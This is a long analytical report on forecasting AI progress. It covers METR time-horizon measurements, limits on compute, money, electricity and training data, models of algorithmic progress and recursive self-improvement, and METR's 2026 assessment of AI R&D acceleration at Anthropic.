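In July 2026 METR compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a continuing project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR measured each agent's expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people on budgets below that amount. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in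 speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

The speedrun is easy to score because success is measured in time. People still got more for their money than agents did at larger budgets, perhaps because volunteers had already improved the project dozens of times and few easy gains were left. Newer models did better than older ones, so agents were improving here too, but six models on one project are too few to establish a growth rate.

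Agents have done worse on research without a clear measure of success. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which frontier agents received the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Similarly, METR found in November 2026 that none of the AI evaluations that models designed for it were useful. Neither result shows how fast agents are improving at open-ended work, because each comes from a single date. Measuring that would require repeating the tests on later models.

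### What the gap means for a forecast

If the horizon on real work is shorter than the benchmark horizon by a constant factor G, and both double every d days, the real-work horizon reaches any given level d · log₂(G) days after the benchmark horizon does. A 33-fold gap is about 5 doublings and a 41-fold gap about 5.4. The delay is therefore 15 or 16 months at METR's fastest recent pace, a doubling every 89 days, and just under three years at the long-run pace of 196 days. If the difference between experts and strangers explains a factor of ten of the gap, the delay at the faster pace falls to five or six months.

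A slower growth rate has a much larger effect, because the delay increases over time. The table below shows when agents would reach 80% success on 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, if growth continued at a constant rate from October 2026. The first row starts from Naam's benchmark-based estimate, and the others start from 16 minutes.

| Starting horizon at 80% success | Doubling time | Reaches 160 hours |
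|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 89 days | Late 2027 |
| 16 minutes | 89 days | Early 2029 |
| 16 minutes | 5 months | 2030 |
| 16 minutes | 196 days | Late 2031 |
| 16 minutes | 19 months | Early 2041 |

The lower starting point delays the date by a little over a year. The rough 80% figures for March to October imply a doubling time of 19 months, and using that instead of 89 days delays the date by another twelve years.

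There is good evidence that time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks, since data from two companies point to this gap and METR's description of its tasks gives reason to expect it. The evidence that horizons also grow much more slowly on real work comes from a few months at one company, where the mix of tasks was changing, and it is far weaker at 50% success. Forecasters should therefore start from the shorter horizon when they predict unsupervised work, but treat the 19-month doubling time as a possibility to test rather than as their central estimate.

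## Whether computing power, money and data can keep growing

One argument that AI progress will slow is based on the supply of inputs rather than on benchmark trends. AI capabilities have grown as developers used more compute, money and data. If these inputs kept growing as fast as they have, they would soon exceed what the world can supply, so their growth has to slow, and progress will slow with it. The argument holds only if growth in the inputs caused the progress, the limits are close, and nothing else makes up for the slower growth in inputs.

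The recent growth rates are hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by only 49% a year. Most of the growth has therefore come from higher spending, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Some of the early growth also came from existing resources that developers could use quickly, but only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how, before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could shift that capacity to AI. Vast quantities of text were also already in digital form.

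### From compute growth to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the link between compute and progress into a formula. They begin with

Y = F(A · C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the training methods. If better methods double A, a training run achieves what previously took twice the compute. F is any smooth function that converts this effective compute, A · C, into a time horizon.

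The next equation describes algorithmic progress, using a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which methods improve, and E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles once its top and bottom grow equally fast. From then on,

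growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

At recent growth rates, Whitfill and colleagues reckon, methods get halfway to this steady state within months.

Now suppose that a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε%, and that training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g. Then

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then double the time the horizon takes to double. These rates are logarithmic, so a drop from fourfold growth a year to twofold, for example, is a halving.

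Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β. With these numbers, ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 if methods stay the same. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments multiplies it by 7.7, because the experiments also improve the methods.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about a 10,000-fold range, with a similar slope in both families. However, most of these horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers therefore call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

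The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that the final rate continues. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than under the old trend, because it is shorter to begin with and more of its doublings fall in the slow period. If ε declines as compute grows, as the flattening suggests it might, the delays would be longer, with one-week tasks at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

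A simpler calculation shows the same effect. In the spring of 2026, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably was 16 hours. A working month, about 167 hours, is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. The second row of the table below starts from 16 minutes, Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks. Both rows assume the horizon now doubles every 3.5 months, close to METR's figure for the period since 2024 on its old suite.

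| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | If compute growth continues | If it halves now | If it halves in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 16 minutes | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months | 53 months |

A slowdown that begins a year from now comes too late to affect the first milestone, but it delays the second by about 20 months. So forecasters need to know both when compute growth will slow and by how much.

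### Whether compute caused the progress

The match between compute and the time horizon since 2019 is weak evidence that more compute lengthens the horizon, because any two quantities that grow exponentially look proportional on a chart. The comparison within the Llama and Qwen families supports the claim better because it holds methods nearly fixed.

Growth in compute does not fully explain progress since 2024. On METR's old suite, the doubling time was 196 days over the full period but 109 days for models released since 2024. If compute alone explained the difference, its growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 18-fold a year. Epoch AI still estimates fivefold growth, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025, and METR has found that compute did not drive the recent acceleration. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning are likelier causes. Slower compute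 growth would not necessarily undo their gains. But if those gains were a one-time improvement, progress could return to its older, slower relationship with compute just as compute growth slows.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI systems cannot speed up algorithmic progress by doing research. Their equation for that progress has only one input, experimental compute. They acknowledge that their forecast applies only while compute, not research labour, is the bottleneck.

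In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation, which makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result would change if AI systems supplied much of the labour. With the values in that appendix, effective research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold a year to twofold. The forecast of a seven-year delay therefore assumes that AI contributes little to AI research.

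### Why larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because bigger investments take longer to complete. It estimated how long projects take, from planning to deploying the resulting model, at different levels of investment in compute.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
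| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises about 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Longer lead times slow investment because the returns are uncertain. Investors who could lose hundreds of billions of dollars prefer to spend in stages and see how well each stage pays before funding the next, so longer stages delay further spending. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead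 times to delay this until about 2035.

The size of the delay is uncertain. Epoch AI says in one place that lead time grows by about a year for each factor of ten and in another that it grows by eight months, and it considers four months plausible. One extra year per factor of ten, added once, would move the trillion-dollar date only to about 2032. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the delays accumulate. Builders can also save time, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A project of that size typically takes one to two years.

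Evidence since then is mixed. The wait between announcing a project and breaking ground has grown, in the direction Epoch AI predicted, according to figures from the consultancy GlobalData reported in IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026). It was just over two years for projects that broke ground between mid-2025 and September 2026, up from about 18 months for those started between 2020 and mid-2025.

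But the leading developers did not slow down. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, and OpenAI's president testified that its spending on compute would triple to $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's 2025 argument also cited Meta's Hyperion site as due in late 2029 or 2030. But in November 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to have more than twice the computing power of today's largest data centre by January 2028.

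One reason may be that investors saw returns quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The lead-time argument relies on uncertainty about demand, and sales growth this fast removes much of that uncertainty while it lasts.

### The developers' share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that they together held 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses.

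This room for growth is limited. Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's stock of chips and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would pass a third after two years and reach about 84% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

The supply of new computing power is growing more slowly than the computing power the developers use. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Once the developers could no longer take a larger share of the supply, maintaining their fourfold annual growth would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chip performance for the same money kept improving by 49% a year. If that spending were $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch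 AI takes as a possible figure, it would have to exceed $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Longer training runs cannot fill the gap for long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by about 2029 (range 2026 to 2036). Developers are unlikely to train for much longer than that. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

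Developers could also move chips from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training uses only about a tenth of research compute, so there is plenty to move. Epoch AI thought such a shift could sustain fivefold growth for one or two years, but it would leave less compute for the experiments that improve methods.

The claim that compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate is therefore sound for the years around 2030, unless AI has transformed the economy by then. It is weaker for 2027 and 2028, when the leading developers should still be able to expand.

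### Electricity, memory chips and building sites

Shortages could slow growth sooner than that. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency lowered its projection because it expects shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging to last for years. Earlier that year, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecast that a shortage of fast memory for AI chips would last until at least the end of 2027.

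Electricity grids expand more slowly than data centres. GlobalData estimates that new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to build, while a data centre takes 1 to 3. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. Some developers generate their own power from gas, but gas turbines are in short supply.

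These limits have not stopped rapid growth so far. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large AI data centres. According to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026), their combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years, and it will reach roughly 50 gigawatts when they are complete. One gigawatt is enough to power about a million US homes.

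Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that electricity and chip production were unlikely to prevent the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, provided investment continued. They cite estimates that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts and that US construction can probably support about 10. They also cite a study in which chip production could allow 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, while growth at the existing rate would require 10,000 times. The margin looks thinner with Epoch AI's newer figure of fivefold annual growth, which would multiply compute by almost 80,000 over seven years.

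Data centre capacity can grow rapidly even if many planned projects fail, because companies announce far more than they intend to build. Bernstein analysts judged only about 35% of planned US projects credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026), and at least 47 large ones were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. The Week's *Data centers* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that half of planned capacity might be completed in the near term.

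Construction is a better indicator. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to find that US developers began work on 8.4 gigawatts of data center capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. In October they started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record. About 58 gigawatts were under construction, compared with 65 in operation.

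A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will open by late 2028 is already under way. If developers began building fewer sites in 2027 and the drop lasted, it would mostly affect the compute available in 2029. Politics could cause such a drop, because nine states, with 41% of planned US capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause.

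Construction delays have a more immediate effect. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that 30 to 50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 may slip to 2027 or later, and that Microsoft cut its annual investment forecast by $5 billion because partners were behind schedule. If a developer planned to quadruple its compute every year but all its new capacity came six months late, it would have half the planned compute at any given time, though its compute could still grow at the planned rate. The delays would cause a lasting slowdown only if they kept getting longer.

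### How a fall in investment would reach training runs

Money could run short before chips or electricity do. The IEA points out that companies can no longer cover data-centre investment from their own funds, so the pace of investment now depends on lenders and shareholders. In November the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

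The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker supports the companies that buy its chips. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such arrangements make it hard to tell how much underlying demand there is. According to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the Bank of England found that some private credit funds were already choosing more carefully which data centres to finance, and that trouble at one firm could affect financing for similar projects.

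OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a loss of confidence could affect them in two ways. If a cloud company can no longer borrow cheaply, it postpones a data centre, and about two years later there are fewer chips to rent. The effect is faster if the developers themselves cannot raise money. A developer that spends more than it earns needs new funding to pay its rent, and without it must cut either the compute that serves its customers or the compute for research. It would probably cut research first, because its customers provide the revenue.

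Strong demand makes a collapse less likely. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. This demand supports investment but also makes research more expensive. The hourly cost of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

If investment fell, developers would still have their existing chips, which would limit the effect. The table below gives a rough estimate of the effect in the first year. It assumes that sales of new computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips improve by 49% a year for the same money and do not wear out, and that the leading developers' compute grows at the same rate as the world's stock. The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' formula, with a baseline in which the horizon doubles every 3.5 months when compute grows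 fourfold a year.

| Spending on AI chips | Growth of the world's stock in a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 68%, as on the recent trend | 2.5-fold | 5 months |
| Stays the same | 1.9-fold | 8 months |
| Falls by half | 1.4-fold | 13 months |

Even if spending fell by half, the horizon would nearly double within a year, which would be a severe slowdown but not a stall. If spending stayed flat for many years, the stock's growth would approach 1.49-fold a year and the horizon's doubling time would approach about 12 months. The formula exaggerates the slowdown at first, because in the equation for algorithmic progress, methods keep improving when experimental compute stops growing, but more and more slowly.

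A crash could still slow progress more than these averages suggest. If a leading developer went bankrupt, its researchers and unfinished work might be lost for a time, even though others would use its chips. Progress would probably stall only if spending stayed very low for several years or if something other than compute ran out.

### Training text and its substitutes

The supply of human writing grows far more slowly than the demand for training data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use. It projected that, if trends continued, developers would be training on nearly all of that text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

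In the most efficient training runs, model size and the amount of training text grow in roughly equal proportion, so the text needed grows with about the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year. The Llama 3.1 models of 2024 used about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock of text. A developer starting from there would use up the stock in under four years, around 2028.

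Bengio and colleagues cite a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality text on the public internet, and note that training sets are already approaching it. The estimates differ 30-fold, presumably because their definitions of usable text differ. By either estimate, there is too little human-written text for training sets to keep growing at the recent rate for another decade.

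Developers have several substitutes for high-quality text. Video, for example, could provide 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens, but a frame of video usually contains less meaning than a paragraph, and developers need new techniques to extract what is useful.

Models can also write their own training data, known as synthetic data. This works best on tasks that a computer can grade, where reinforcement learning can reward the model's successful attempts. People don't have to write the solutions, so the supply of training examples no longer depends on how much they have written. Developers trained reasoning models this way on millions of solutions that the models had generated. Performance on mathematics and programming then improved quickly, even though OpenAI's pretraining gains had been small. This is good evidence that a shortage of text need not stop progress.

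Developers who train models on automatically graded tasks need a continuing supply of tasks at the right difficulty, because a task that a model always or never solves provides no information about which attempts were better. As models improve, those tasks get longer, and each attempt uses more compute but still produces only one grade. Using these tasks to make up for a shortage of data therefore increases the demand for compute.

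The more serious limit is in subjects where answers can't be checked reliably, such as strategic planning, creative writing and the choice of scientific hypotheses. If models train on unchecked output from earlier models, errors can accumulate over generations, a process called model collapse. One possible remedy that Bengio and colleagues describe is to train separate models as graders. This could work wherever judging an answer is easier than producing one, but in February 2026 they considered it largely theoretical.

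A shortage of human text is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to end it. AI can continue to improve at programming and mathematics by training on graded tasks, but it may improve more slowly in fields that depend on judgement. METR's November 2026 results fit that pattern, although they do not show that a lack of data is the cause.

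## Whether AI research speeds itself up or meets diminishing returns

The forecasts of a slowdown driven by compute assume that AI contributes little to AI research, while the main argument for acceleration assumes that it contributes a lot, and increasingly so. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If better systems do more of that work, the next ones will arrive sooner and speed it up again.

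There is good evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff delegating more AI development to the company's own models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

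The argument also depends on AI's help growing faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even fully automated research could stall if each improvement is harder to find than the last. They therefore ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

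### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency, the A in Whitfill and colleagues' formula, has risen quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Researchers usually estimate A by working out how much capability should have risen from extra compute alone and attributing the rest to better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that pretraining became about three times as efficient each year. For the whole training process, including the stages after pretraining, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain is 3.5-fold, while Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that it is tenfold. The higher figure is hard to check because developers have published little since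 2024 about the compute used to develop their models.

A single yearly rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that many gains depend on the scale of training. Two of the largest came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer that language models use today, and from a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. Both saved a much larger fraction of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over the period studied, algorithmic progress made frontier training tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models gained little more from it than from better hardware.

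If most improvements need large training runs to pay off, a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until the developer has more compute. If T stopped growing, capability would stall at T², however good the methods became.

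A less pessimistic explanation for the same finding is that developers expected compute to keep growing, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data cannot show how much progress this search would bring, because frontier developers have never had to rely on it.

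### The feedback model

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress also shows the effect of feedback, once total research effort R replaces experimental compute:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

R combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments, and k is a constant. As before, λ determines how much additional effort helps, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If R stays fixed, progress slows as A rises.

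Now suppose AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A, so doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. The growth rate then becomes k · A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the invented example below, β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes eight months.

| λ/β | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 months | 7.0 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |
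| 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.8 | 8 months | 9.2 months | 13.9 months | 28 months |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that A would become infinite after about five years. No real process could do that, so the formula must fail before then. In the bottom row, progress continues but slows. A modest difference in λ/β therefore leads to very different outcomes, and the value of about 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues cite is too close to 1 for us to tell which to expect.

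Research effort (R) may not rise in step with efficiency (A). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in A adds about 15 ECI points, so each point corresponds to roughly 15% more efficiency. They put λ/β at 1 because, in steady growth, it equals the ratio of the growth rates of A and R, and both had been growing about threefold a year. The acceleration would then sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised R by at least 15%.

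They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes only engineers' work, which is one part of research effort. But the 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit per point was probably rising, so the latest points may add more.

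The calculation is also sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The table below keeps research effort growing threefold a year and changes only the growth rate of A.

| Yearly growth of A | λ/β | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With Anson Ho's tenfold estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold since developers began using coding agents heavily, which would bring λ/β back down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reached a similar result with a different model, which separates AI's ability to take over new research tasks from the cost of the tasks it can already do. Tadepalli simulated many combinations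 of plausible values, holding compute and human labour fixed, and acceleration became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all other factors combined.

A feedback loop that falls short of the threshold can still speed up progress. If its strength is G, with the threshold at G = 1, one step of progress leads to G further steps, those lead to G² more, and so on. When G is constant and below 1, the steps total 1/(1 − G), including the first, so progress settles at that multiple of its pace without feedback. A rise of 9% per ECI point gives a G of about 0.56 and a pace 2.3 times as fast. Unlike a self-sustaining acceleration, this faster pace lasts only while compute and staff keep growing.

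### Scarce experiments and work that AI cannot do

The model treats research effort as one quantity, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI multiplies research labour while the compute for experiments stays the same, the benefit depends on how well labour can replace compute. The table shows three simple cases in which labour and compute matter equally at the start.

| How labour (L) and experiments (E) combine | Research effort if L rises tenfold |
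|---|---|
| Either can replace the other: (L + E)/2 | 5.5 times |
| Each partly replaces the other: √(L · E) | 3.2 times |
| Each is useless without the other: min(L, E) | No change |

In the middle case, if AI labour grows in proportion to A, research effort grows only in proportion to the square root of A. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires λ/β to exceed 2 instead of 1. In the last case, extra labour has no effect until compute grows too.

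Past data do not show which case is closest to reality. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of such a model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got inconclusive results. Better methods relieve some of the compute shortage, because a developer that doubles its training efficiency can train twice as many experimental models of a given capability on the same chips. This helps less if researchers can see a new idea's value only in a large training run, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is often the case.

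Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, and that both are necessary. If AI cuts the coding time to zero, a project that took ten weeks still takes five, so research is at most twice as fast. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / (1 − f + f/s).

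| Share of research time spent on coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 4.7 times | 10 times |

The limit rises as AI takes over other parts of the job. It also depends on the parts always being combined in fixed proportions. When code is easy to produce, researchers can change how they work, for instance by testing many ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

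Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. A commenter on Kwa's post argued that the eightfold rise suggests non-coding work is not a strict bottleneck. If it were, and took half the time as in the example above, researchers could use at most twice as much code. But some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Another commenter described testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

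Similar limits apply to the algorithms that AI improves. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them nearly free. Total cost then falls by at most half, and progress stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Some of the easier improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

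*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an autonomous agent to a robot that picks only the apples within easy reach. METR's NanoGPT experiment fits this description. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from human labour. This is evidence against a self-accelerating loop driven by agents working alone in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about people and agents working together, since a person can direct the agent to a new place to look for improvements.

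### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders relied on public models and companies' statements to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was the first detailed outside look at internal data. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November.

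According to long extracts quoted by thezvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures on training compute and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests. In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it.

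By METR's main measurement, scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's safety report for Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Considering all the evidence, METR put the acceleration on well-specified tasks at about twofold, but would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

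METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, and would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution.

The investigators also looked for anything that would soon stop the acceleration, and found no significant limit on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. They were not confident in this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more information. The result is still more informative than the theory. A July 2026 note for METR, by two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,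 had reviewed the possible bottlenecks without finding overwhelming evidence for any of them.

The result surprised METR's own staff. Diminishing returns and the dependence on compute had made a clear acceleration seem unlikely, METR explains in the report's opening, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

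The redactions are the main reason for caution. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Readers can examine the AECI figures, but they have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration AI caused and whether it will continue.

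### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the additional growth in effective compute. Suppose compute and methods each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. Doubling the total to four requires three units from methods, so algorithmic progress has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

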